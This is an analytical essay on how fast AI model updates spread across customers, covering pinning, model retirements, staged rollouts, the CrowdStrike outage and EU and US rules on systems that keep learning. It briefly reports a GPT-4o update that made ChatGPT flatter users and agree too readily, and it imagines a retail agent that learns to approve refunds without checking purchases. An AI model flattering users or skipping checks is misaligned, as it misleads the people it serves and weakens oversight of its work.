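Large businesses can often keep a model longer. On November 16, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash among the models for one of its business services, more than five weeks after Google had replaced it for other developers. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* shows Claude Sonnet 4.5 running until April 8, 2027, over four months after Anthropic turned it off. But a reseller can also drop a model early. GitHub's Copilot stopped offering Gemini 2.5 Pro on July 31, four months before Google did, as GitHub announced in *Upcoming deprecation of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026).

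Staying on an old model can be expensive. For models launched before September 7, 2026, AWS lets the model's developer raise the price in the last months before retirement. According to the blog Barking Iguana, the price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice what Anthropic charged when the model was new.

### A company that pins on release day

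Suppose a company adopted Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the day it came out and changed nothing until it had to.

| Date | Event | Days since pinning |
|---|---|---:|
| Sep 29, 2025 | Company pins Sonnet 4.5 | 0 |
| Feb 17, 2026 | Anthropic releases Sonnet 4.6 | 141 |
| Jun 30, 2026 | Anthropic releases Sonnet 5 | 274 |
| Sep 28, 2026 | Anthropic releases Sonnet 5.5 | 364 |
| Sep 30, 2026 | Anthropic announces Sonnet 4.5's retirement | 366 |
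| Nov 30, 2026 | Sonnet 4.5 stops working on Anthropic's API | 427 |
| Apr 8, 2027 | Sonnet 4.5 stops working on Amazon Bedrock | 556 |

If a better learning algorithm had first been released in Sonnet 4.6, this company could have continued without it for 286 days on Anthropic's API, or 415 days on Amazon's. Both delays are far longer than the thirty-day window for "simultaneous" improvement.

Even then, the company doesn't have to move to the newest model. If the algorithm had first arrived in Sonnet 5.5, the company could have avoided it for at least 275 days by switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 5, which Anthropic will keep until at least June 30, 2027. In general, a customer can postpone an improvement until the provider retires the last version without it. If the provider retires that version L days after its release, and the improvement arrives g days after that same release, the longest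 delay is L − g days.

None of these policies limits how long a provider may keep an old model. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a GPT-4 snapshot dated March 14, 2023, ran until March 26, 2026. The first GPT-5 snapshot will shut down on December 11, after sixteen months. Customers therefore can't rely on the longest delays, and the 56-day delay for Gemini 3.7 Flash suggests that at least one provider is willing to make them very short.

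Early adopters can switch versions whenever they like, but a retirement date also makes everyone who has waited switch by the same deadline. If a third of a model's work were still on the old version in its last month, that third would change within thirty days, and those customers might skip two or three versions at once. When Google reroutes requests, the remaining customers all change on the same day.

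### How quickly customers move

The best public figure is for ChatGPT. According to eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT*, OpenAI reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of use had shifted to GPT-5.2, which was then about seven weeks old. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated could be about 100,000 people.

The 0.1% figure overstates how willingly people upgrade. OpenAI offered GPT-4o only to paying users by then, so most of the other 99.9% couldn't have picked it. The figure shows how completely a provider can move people by changing the default, but it is weak evidence of what they would have chosen.

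There seem to be no comparable figures for companies that use the API. VentureBeat reported that one chat version of GPT-4o had relatively low API use compared with GPT-5.1, but gave no number. In September 2026 Google stopped letting new users adopt the Gemini 2.5 models, partly to keep enough capacity for "ongoing legacy workflows". The models were fifteen months old, so a fair number of developers must still have depended on them. In November a developer on OpenAI's forum asked the company to keep GPT-4.1 until a "genuine behavioral replacement" existed. This suggests that some customers stay with an older model because a newer one would behave differently, even if it were better on average.

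### Staged releases and the GPT-4o rollback

A provider that controls the default can still introduce a model gradually. In a staged release, it sends perhaps 1% of conversations to the new version and automatically checks whether errors, response times, complaints or blocked outputs have increased compared with the old version. If none have, it raises the share to 10%, then 50%, then 100%. Otherwise, it performs a rollback, returning the traffic to the old weights, which it has kept running.

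For a popular service, these stages can be short. Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day and tests a new version on 100,000 of them. If users normally complain about 2% of conversations, the provider expects about 2,000 complaints, with a standard deviation of about 44. A fault that raised the rate to 2.2% would produce about 2,200, far more than chance would plausibly explain, so one day is enough to detect it. If the fault affected only one specialised job that made up 1% of those conversations, collecting equally strong evidence would take a hundred days.

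The checks also have to measure the right thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them far too readily. The company finished the release on April 25 and on April 28 began rolling it back, which took about a day. The following month, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The results of its automatic tests looked good, and users in an A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the formal tests measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update anyway.

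In this small case of pooling, OpenAI combined reactions from many people, and the resulting lesson reached a service with hundreds of millions of users within days. The lesson was bad, and the same central control let OpenAI remove it almost as fast. Programs pinned to a dated GPT-4o snapshot kept their old weights throughout.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for flattery, let some users try updates early, announce even subtle changes, and hold back a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when its metrics looked good. These steps would make each release take somewhat longer. A company that wants to ship a learned improvement every week would have to complete them within a week or skip some.

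### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of these subscribers had needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's manner. Nairametrics (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

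OpenAI has since made replacement more gradual for people who pay. When GPT-5.1 arrived in November 2025, subscribers could keep using GPT-5 for three months. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT just fifteen days later, on February 13, but business, enterprise and university customers had until April 3 to move the custom assistants they had built on it. OpenAI also added settings for tone and warmth so that people could adjust a new model instead of keeping an old one. API customers lost one chat version of GPT-4o that February too, but two dated snapshots will run until January 14, 2027.

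Even after these changes, a ChatGPT user who does nothing gets the new model as soon as it becomes the default. The extra months help only users who choose the old model. A fleet made up mainly of users who don't switch back would easily pass the halfway mark within thirty days.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On June 12, 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic disabled both for every customer. The US government had ordered it to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In a statement that Lutkus quotes, Anthropic said it had to turn the models off for everyone to be sure of complying. It restored Fable 5 on July 1.

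Pinning didn't protect customers, because a fixed model name is useless if the provider refuses to run the model. Anthropic's notice period didn't help either. Customers could go back to Opus and Anthropic's other models, which the order didn't affect, and many had probably not yet moved anything important to a three-day-old model.

The episode shows that a provider can change what all its customers run in one evening, at least by withdrawing a model. Imposing an upgrade is harder because customers' software has to work with the replacement, but Google's rerouting shows that a provider can do that too. The main barriers to forcing an improvement on everyone overnight are the provider's own policy and its customers' likely anger.

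### Changes that a pin doesn't stop

A provider can also change a pinned model's behaviour without replacing it. Anthropic keeps a model's weights and configuration fixed for as long as its name is in use, but says that the request router, the safety filters and the sampling software (which picks each word from the model's probabilities) can change. It describes the resulting differences as minor and occasional. The effect can be larger in a consumer product. The router that chose between faster and more capable versions of GPT-5 failed for part of the model's first day in ChatGPT, and Altman said this had made GPT-5 seem much dumber.

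A safety filter could suddenly stop an agent from doing a job, but neither a filter nor a router can add much to its skills, whereas memory can. If a provider keeps a library of skill files on its own servers and every agent consults it, a new file can reach pinned and unpinned customers in the same hour. A pinned customer's agent could then do something it couldn't do the day before, even though its weights hadn't changed. To prevent this, the customer would have to pin the library too, and current promises about model names don't clearly cover one.

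### Pinning an agent that learns

With an agent that keeps learning, a customer could freeze the weights, freeze only the learning algorithm, or freeze neither.

Suppose an insurer's AI agent refused a claim for a flooded kitchen on November 4, and on December 4 a complaints officer asks the insurer to reproduce the decision.

If the insurer froze the weights, including any adapter, it can run the claim through the same model. But the agent may have added notes to its memory since then, perhaps about a policy exclusion it used to overlook, so the insurer also has to restore the notes and tools of November 4. The answer may still vary, because models generate text partly at random. Developers used to limit this randomness by setting a value called temperature to zero, but Anthropic removed that setting from its newest API version in October, and Google has started to phase it out. The insurer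 could instead run the claim a hundred times. If the agent refuses it 97 times, the original decision was at least typical.

If the insurer froze only the learning algorithm, the agent will have had another month of claims to learn from by December, and it might well pay then. The insurer needs a copy of what the agent had learned by November 4. It could save one every night. A 160-megabyte adapter, a typical size for a small model, would take up about 58 gigabytes over a year, which is cheap to store. Saving all the weights of a model as large as Thomson every night would take about 290 terabytes a year. Alternatively, the insurer could repeat the learning from a log of every claim up to November 4, in the same order, though the result might not be exactly the same.

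If the insurer froze neither, the provider may have changed the base model too, and a saved adapter might not fit its successor. The insurer can reproduce the decision only if the provider still runs the old model. This problem already exists without any learning. An insurer that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a decision on November 29 would have got an error message if it had tried to rerun the decision on December 4. One that used Gemini 2.5 Pro would have got an answer, but from Gemini 3.8 Flash. If nobody at the company had read Google's notice, the complaints officer might have attributed any difference in the answer to the original model.

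Some of the necessary tools are already on sale. Google Cloud's memory service keeps a history of revisions to an agent's memories and lets customers set how long to keep it. Google also saves checkpoints while it fine-tunes a customer's version of Gemini 3.8 Flash. The revision history and checkpoints would help the insurer reconstruct what its agent knew in November, provided the base model was still available.

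A cautious insurer would probably freeze its agent for a month at a time. One copy would handle claims without changing while another learned in the background, and on the first of each month the insurer would save the old copy and switch to the new one. The provider could add lessons from other customers to the new copy if the contract allowed it. A lesson that arrived on a random day would take about fifteen days on average to reach the working copy, and never much more than thirty, so most improvements would still arrive within the thirty-day window. The delay would become much longer only if the insurer needed a further two months to test and approve each copy.

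## How slowly companies upgrade software, and whether AI will follow

An insurer that takes an extra two months to approve each new version of its agent would still be quick by the standards of business software. Companies often run old versions for years after a better one appears, and some keep them long after the vendor stops fixing security flaws. If they treat AI the same way, an improvement could take years to spread through the fleet. But the slowest upgrades mostly involve software that customers install on their own machines, while AI providers mostly run their models centrally.

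### Windows after its deadlines

Microsoft released Windows 11 in October 2021. In mid-2025, half of business-managed Windows devices still hadn't switched to it, according to a count of more than a million machines by the software company ControlUp, reported by TechRadar. Windows 11 therefore took nearly four years to reach the halfway mark. An improvement would have to pass that mark in thirty days to count as "simultaneous".

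Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 on October 14, 2025. *Windows 10 Holdouts Carry Three Times the Risk of Windows 11* (Libeer, 2026) tracks the system's use on business networks with data from Lansweeper, a company that helps firms keep track of their equipment. Windows 10 ran on about 50% of the machines in mid-2025, a little over 40% when support ended, and 16.9% in July 2026, so most of the drop came after the deadline.

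Some users similarly kept running earlier versions of Windows after newer ones came out, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft cuts support for Windows 7, but that's no cause for alarm* and Windows Latest's *Windows 7 market share* (2020).

| Old version | Support ended | Share still running it | Months after support ended |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Windows XP | April 2014 | just over 18% | 9 |
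| Windows 7 | January 2020 | 17.6% | 11 |
| Windows 10 (business machines) | October 2025 | 16.9% | 9 |

The match is partly coincidence, because the XP and Windows 7 figures include home computers. On a broader count, Windows 10 has kept more of its share. StatCounter, which measures web traffic, put it at 26.45% of Windows PCs in February 2026, according to TechRadar's *Has the death of Windows 10 finally begun?* (2026). In November it still accounted for almost 28% of desktop web traffic worldwide, according to the Dutch trade article *Een jaar na einde support Windows 10* (2026).

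Customers can hold out this long because Windows 10 machines still work, whereas requests to a retired AI model usually return an error. Microsoft also sells businesses extra security updates for €130 per device in the second year, which is twice the first year's price, and the price will double again in the third.

### Why firms wait

SAP, a German company, makes the software that many large firms use for their accounts, orders and stock. It launched its current system, S/4HANA, in 2015. By the end of 2024, only 39% of customers on the previous system, ECC, had bought a licence for the new one, according to Gartner's *SAP S/4HANA adoption reaches 39% of ECC customers by Q4 2024* (2025). Buying a licence is only the start of a migration. SAP plans to end mainstream support for ECC in 2027. ITdaily's *Half of SAP customers will miss the 2027 migration deadline* describes a survey in Germany,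 Austria and Switzerland in which 4% of customers didn't plan to switch until the end of 2033.

Customisation is a large part of why these upgrades are slow. The consultancy EY describes ECC systems that firms have altered over decades and that contain code few people still understand. Every alteration may need rewriting and testing, and staff have to learn new procedures. MyBusinessFuture's *SAP S/4HANA Migration* (2026) cites a study in which 60% of migrations missed their targets for budget, schedule or quality. Specialists are also scarce. SAPinsider, which surveys SAP's customers, estimates that 20,000 to 25,000 of them have yet to buy an S/4HANA licence and will compete for the same experts. The Gartner analyst Di Capua says many customers also struggle to show that the move would pay for itself.

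Healthcare and pharmaceutical companies still ran Windows 10 on 23% of their machines in Libeer's data, about twice the share at technology firms. Hardware was rarely the obstacle, since only 1.1% of those remaining machines could not run Windows 11. In some industries, a firm has to wait for an equipment maker to certify the new system. A Lansweeper specialist told Computer Weekly that small firms lag because they lack bulk discounts and dedicated IT staff, and because regulators and insurers put less pressure on them.

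Firms are slow to install even security patches, which are usually free and much smaller than a new operating system. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers were already exploiting. The average Windows 11 machine in Libeer's data had 652 known flaws unfixed, although Microsoft still supports that version. One reason firms delay is fear of outages, since a bad patch, like an attack, can stop a factory.

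Only some of these causes apply to a model that runs on a provider's servers. Customers don't have to buy new computers or convert twenty years of accounts. But a firm that has built instructions, tools and tests around one model has to check that they work with the next, and any adapter may need retraining. A bank might well schedule that work for the next quarter.

### Software on the vendor's servers

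When a vendor runs one shared copy of a program, it can upgrade all its customers together. Webmail users, for example, can't stay on last year's version if they dislike the new one. Sharing also spreads failures. Euronews reported that a single cloud outage in June 2025 hit Google Cloud, Cloudflare and Spotify.

Moving to hosted software can itself be slow. ERP Today's *RISE with SAP* reports a survey of 122 SAP professionals in which 30% had fully moved to SAP's private cloud edition, up from 19% a year earlier.

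AI models fall between hosted and installed software, because the provider runs the machines but many business customers can ask for a fixed snapshot. The security company CrowdStrike similarly shared control with its customers in 2024, when one of its updates caused one of the largest computer failures in history.

### How one file crashed 8.5 million machines

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors companies' computers for signs of attack. It relies on a program called the sensor, which runs on each machine so deep inside Windows that a fault can crash the whole computer.

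CrowdStrike updated the sensor in two ways. It released new versions of the program, and customers could install the latest one or stay one or two versions behind, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Mount Holyoke College's *Understand Crowdstrike Falcon Sensor updates* gives one version behind as the default, which usually means a sensor not much more than 30 days old. Between versions, CrowdStrike sent out content updates with new patterns for the sensor to look for, sometimes ten or twelve a day, according to The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024). Customers couldn't delay these content updates, so the updates took effect at once, according to iTnews' *CrowdStrike promises more testing of security content updates*.

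The fault dated from version 7.11, which CrowdStrike released on February 28, 2024. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces it to a new template for detecting attacks. The template's definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Testing missed the mismatch because the test patterns accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never had to read it. The first four sets of patterns that CrowdStrike sent to customers also accepted any value for that input, and they worked.

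On July 19, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released a file that required a particular value for the 21st input. Its automatic checker approved the file because the checker was also written for 21 inputs. On customers' machines, the sensor tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, reached memory beyond the list, and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices, fewer than 1% of Windows machines, though these included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. Withdrawing the file did not fix machines that had already crashed, and it took until July 29 to bring about 99% of sensors back online.

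Even customers who stayed two versions behind almost certainly had the faulty code. The file crashed sensors from version 7.11 onwards. That version was almost five months old by July, and new releases came out roughly every month. Windows machines that were offline during those 78 minutes were not affected.

### A fixed model with changing lessons

An AI provider could easily end up with the same arrangement. Imagine a retailer that pins its customer-service agent to a model it has tested for two months. The agent also reads a library of lessons, which the provider rewrites every night from the work of all its customers. One night the provider adds a lesson about settling small refunds faster. The lesson works well with newer models, but it exposes a new weakness in the retailer's older model, which starts approving refunds without checking for a purchase.

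The retailer might take longer to notice a problem than CrowdStrike's customers did. A crashed computer is obvious, but an agent that has learned to skip a check keeps working, perhaps faster than before.

The CrowdStrike failure also weakens the institutional argument's premise that companies upgrade slowly. Many customers had chosen to delay new versions, but CrowdStrike still changed their machines within 78 minutes. A useful lesson could spread through a fleet of AI agents just as quickly if customers accepted an update channel outside their version controls.

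CrowdStrike has since corrected the number of inputs, made the sensor check the length of the list, begun releasing content in stages, and given customers more control over that channel. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reports that customers can set separate schedules for test machines, workstations and critical systems, or pin content to a fixed version. CrowdStrike's *default_content_update_policy* lets customers get content early, wait up to 72 hours after general release, or pause it altogether, though they can't pause content that CrowdStrike classes as system-critical.

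A delay of a few hours would have avoided the July file. Even the full 72 hours would barely slow an improvement measured over thirty days. Pinning or pausing updates could slow it a great deal, but customers who do that for long lose protection against new attacks. If buyers of learning agents asked for similar controls and mostly chose short delays, they would catch many of the obvious faults and the fleet could still improve within a week.

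### Receiving an upgrade and reorganising around it

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued since April 2025 that AI will change society at the pace at which people and organisations change. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal" despite their enormous effects. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate this position for much stronger models in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think human and organisational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than AI progress will.

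They use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They criticise people who treat such delays as permanent, and argue that once someone has found the bottleneck, the next question is whether drug testing could itself become faster.

This claim is about AI's effects and doesn't imply that customers will be slow to get new models. American factories, for example, had electric power decades before it brought them large gains. The economic historian Paul David described how factories that swapped a steam engine for a large electric motor gained fairly little at first. Much larger gains came after owners had given machines their own motors and rearranged the factory floor.

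An insurer could go through the same two stages with an agent. Its procedure might have the agent draft a letter, a clerk check the policy and a manager approve the payment. If the provider switches the agent to a model that can settle a whole claim, the letters improve that day. But the insurer may take a year to redesign the procedure, because it has to decide who is responsible for a wrong payment and what the clerks will do instead.

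If every insurer did this, the whole fleet's abilities would jump at once while the industry changed slowly. So Kapoor and colleagues can be right about the economy even if the institutional argument doesn't hold for the fleet. Slow reorganisation would still hold back learning on the job, because an agent that only drafts letters gains no experience of settling claims to add to a shared pool.

### Whether AI will speed up its own adoption

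Companies have adopted AI faster than they replaced Windows 10. JPMorgan, for example, went from restricting ChatGPT to giving staff an assistant in about eighteen months. New versions can spread even faster when the provider sets the default, as happened when ChatGPT moved to GPT-5.2, but a fast upgrade is weak evidence that people work differently afterwards.

Demand for AI also gives companies a reason to replace old software. SAPinsider's *ERP Migration and Transformation 2026* (2026) finds that the end of support has been the main reason for moving to S/4HANA for three years, but that access to generative AI is a growing influence. In ERP Today's survey, 43% of respondents said generative AI was influencing their decisions.

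Agents might also do much of the migration. They can already do very large programming jobs, such as building practice environments for Grok 4.5. Converting old SAP code should suit them, because they can run the old and new systems on the same invoices and compare the results. Deciding which of a company's four approval procedures to keep is harder to check. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote.

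How much time agents save therefore depends on how much of the work they can speed up. A 24-month migration might include 14 months of code and testing and 10 months of decisions, training and approvals. If agents did the first part ten times faster, the project would take a little over eleven months, and speeding up that part further could not bring the total below ten. Agents could even delay some migrations, because a firm that can use an agent to understand its old custom code has less reason to abandon it.

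Switching AI models takes much less work than upgrading software, and agents could do most of it. An insurer's agent could rerun 10,000 past claims on a new model overnight and list every decision that changed. If there were 140, a claims manager might review them in a few days. The insurer would then have little technical reason to wait for months, though it might still need approval from a risk committee that meets only once a quarter.

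## Rules for AI systems that change after approval

An insurer can speed up upgrades by asking its risk committee to meet more often, but a company that makes diagnostic software has less control over the timing. The law may require an assessment before the product goes on sale, and the certificate covers the version that was tested. An agent that learns from its work soon differs from that version. If every change needed new approval, regulation would delay continual learning even where customers had agreed to it. Lawmakers in the EU and the United States have tried to avoid this by letting companies get certain changes approved in advance.

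### When a changed system counts as a new one in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that judge creditworthiness and those in many medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those for accuracy, data quality and human oversight. An outside organisation, called a notified body, takes part in the assessment for these medical devices, while providers of credit-scoring systems do the assessment themselves.

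Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any such modification. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

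The value of this exception depends on how specific the description has to be. A company can easily describe a plan to retrain a scan reader every month on more scans of the same type, but it can't list what an office agent will learn from its next thousand tasks. The company could instead describe limits on the changes, such as a minimum accuracy and a list of forbidden actions, but it isn't clear that this would be enough.

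Article 15 adds a duty to control feedback loops, in which a learning system's biased outputs affect what it learns next. Suppose a lending agent starts refusing applicants from one district. It gets no data on whether they would have repaid, so its later learning can't correct the mistake. The provider might have the bank approve a small random sample of the refused applicants, then compare their repayments with the agent's predictions.

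None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For medical devices, they are postponed to August 2028, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* by Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026).

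Separate rules already cover general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. European Commission guidelines treat a developer's later training as part of the same model's life, so an update doesn't create a new model. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original, and its duties then cover only the modification. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for the most capable class of models and a third of 10^23 for the rest.

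Private learning at one customer would almost never reach this threshold. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens and a hospital then trains it on 10 million more every night. If each token takes the same amount of computing power, the hospital would need about 1,370 years to reach one third of the computing power used in the original training.

### Change plans for US medical devices

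The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also reviews a medical device as it stands at one point in time, and a significant change normally needs a new submission. Since 2022, federal law has let manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan in their application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts:

1. A description of each planned change, preferably a small number of specific ones
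2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with pass marks set in advance
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks

A manufacturer that follows the plan can release the update without going back to the FDA. If it departs from the plan, it will probably need a new submission, and selling the changed device without one can be illegal. The FDA (2025) has since reissued the guidance, dated August 2025.

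The 2024 text explicitly includes "continuous learning", meaning updates that software makes automatically. A manufacturer has to state whether a person will review each update, how often updates will happen, and whether all devices will change the same way or each will adapt to its own hospital. The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic updates but regards them as more complex, and it suggests limiting how far the updates can go.

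Under these plans, new learned content faces less review than new learning algorithms. Once the FDA approves a method for retraining a product, what the product learns by that method can reach hospitals without further review. Adopting a better method requires changing the plan, and the FDA expects most plan changes to need a new submission. Customers' training bans have the opposite effect because they block shared content but allow new algorithms. A provider upgrading a fleet of medical agents could therefore face both obstacles.

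### An approved plan in use

Fibresolve, which the FDA authorised in 2024 with a plan, analyses chest scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and result on a breathing test, and falls back on version 1 if any of these is missing.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 1 detected 41.0% of the cases and version 2 detected 44.6%, a difference of three patients. Version 1 correctly ruled out the disease in 86.6% of the other patients, and version 2 did so in 88.0%. These gains could easily be due to chance, but the plan didn't require an improvement. Version 2 had to meet the same detection and rule-out targets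 as the original device, and be no more than ten percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure. Some of the researchers work for Fibresolve's maker.

This was a planned upgrade. The new component learned from the same collection of patients as version 1, not from doctors' and patients' use of Fibresolve since its release.

### How many devices have a plan

Few devices have even this much freedom to change. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, looked at 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

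Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) from 2024 alone. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found another 22 among radiology devices cleared in 2025. Those two figures already add up to more than 43, so the researchers must have counted differently. One likely reason is that the FDA's database and its summaries of individual devices don't always agree. They disagreed for 9 of the 34 radiology devices with plans. Adoption seems to be growing. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* counted 12 authorisations that mentioned a plan in the second quarter of 2026.

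There seems to be no public record of an authorised US device that learns continuously in use. The radiology review found that most plans concerned retraining, wider compatibility or better algorithms, and that none of the public summaries described continuous monitoring or a drop in performance that would trigger retraining. Such a device could still exist, because a manufacturer could have put these details in the confidential part of its application.

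Even devices built on language models are rare. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reported that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any that used generative AI. Two weeks later UpDoc announced that its diabetes software, which uses a language model to talk to patients, had received clearance in December 2025, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*. UpDoc's agent collects information and gives patients new instructions under a treatment plan their clinician has specified. MedTech Dive still wrote after August that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The disagreement may be over whether the language model itself performs the medical function.

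### Bank guidance that leaves agents out

In guidance issued in 2011, US regulators told banks to revalidate a model after a material change and to review every model at least once a year. On April 17, 2026, the regulators replaced it with guidance that ties the amount of checking to a model's risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new version as most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the regulators as promising that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism".

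Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that the guidance still applies to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, such as a conventional credit-scoring model. It excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", a phrase quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The agents most likely to learn on the job therefore fall outside the rules on changed models.

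The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that regulators' general risk management expectations still apply to these systems, and that the regulators plan to ask for views on them. But a bank that lets an agent learn every night has no official standard for how often to test it. A cautious bank will probably write its own standard, perhaps by adapting the 2011 guidance, and another bank may choose a much looser one.

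### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53 covers models that a developer trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. The developer must publish a report on each new model of this size, and on each "substantially modified" version of an old one, before or when releasing it. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a model has changed enough to need a report.

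The developer therefore sets its own threshold and chooses which earlier version to compare against. If it compares each night's model with the previous night's, it may never find a substantial change, even though small changes will eventually add up to one when measured against the version in its last report.

New York's RAISE Act, which legislators revised in 2026 to closely match California's approach, takes effect on January 1, 2027. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time and requires yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Yearly audits suit a model that keeps learning better than reports on each release do, because they don't depend on anyone deciding that a new version has arrived. None of the three states' laws requires developers to get state approval before updating a model.

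Wilf-Townsend argues that continual learning makes the computing power used in training a less reliable guide to which models need regulating. California's running total of computing power addresses this only for the developer's own changes. A model could also gain a dangerous ability from its work in one pharmaceutical company's laboratory.

### One agent in a hospital, a bank and an advertising firm

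Suppose one company sells an agent that updates itself every night from the day's work. A hospital uses it to adjust diabetes medication and book appointments. A bank uses it to decide on personal loans, and an advertising firm uses it to write advertisements.

| Task | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting medication | A plan is enough for changes the FDA has approved in advance; other significant changes need a new submission | Significant changes need a new assessment |
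| Booking appointments | No device rule applies | No device rule applies |
| Deciding on loans | No approval needed; general risk-management duties apply | From December 2027, a plan is enough for foreseen changes; substantial ones need a new self-assessment |
| Writing advertisements | No rule on updates | No rule on updates |

On Monday night the hospital's agent gets better at predicting low blood sugar from the readings it already uses. In the United States the hospital could have the improvement on Tuesday if the manufacturer's plan covered this kind of automatic retraining and the new version passed the tests. On Wednesday night the agent learns to set doses for pregnant women, whom its authorisation excludes. A plan normally can't cover that, because the FDA thinks it would be too hard to judge in advance whether the device would remain safe for a new group. The hospital can immediately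 use what the agent learns about booking appointments, because US law excludes administrative software from the definition of a medical device.

The discharge-letter agent described earlier falls somewhere between these. If it suggests an earlier blood test to a doctor, who can check the reasons independently, it may count as decision support outside the FDA's rules. If it orders the test itself, it probably doesn't.

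Even Monday's improvement would be harder for the manufacturer to make in Europe. Freyer and colleagues explain that an update may count as a significant change under current device law, so manufacturers often sell devices with fixed models. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* notes that the law has no explicit provision for self-learning algorithms. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed adding change plans. Freyer and colleagues welcome the idea but point out that innovative systems often change in ways nobody anticipated, which a plan cannot cover.

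If a US bank's agent learns that a certain pattern of card payments predicts default, the bank can act on this without asking its regulator, though it must still obey fair-lending law and give refused applicants specific reasons. A European bank will be able to do the same after 2027 if the agent's provider planned for this kind of change. An advertising firm's agent can learn which headline sells more running shoes and use it the next morning. Consumer law and the GDPR still govern what the agent does and what data it uses, but they don't require anyone to reassess the new version.

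If the provider put all these lessons into one shared base model, the medical device would change too, including its answers to patients. Its manufacturer would have to keep the device on a fixed snapshot and test each new base model before switching to it. The hospital's booking agent could then run on this week's model while its medication agent ran on last year's.

### Inspecting a model that changes every day

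Patel argues that daily updates will make pre-release checks obsolete, because deployment will no longer be a separate step after training. He suggests that a government that wants to evaluate providers for safety inspect them monthly or quarterly. He also thinks it would be unwise to settle on a regulatory system now, when nobody knows what the technology will look like in a year.

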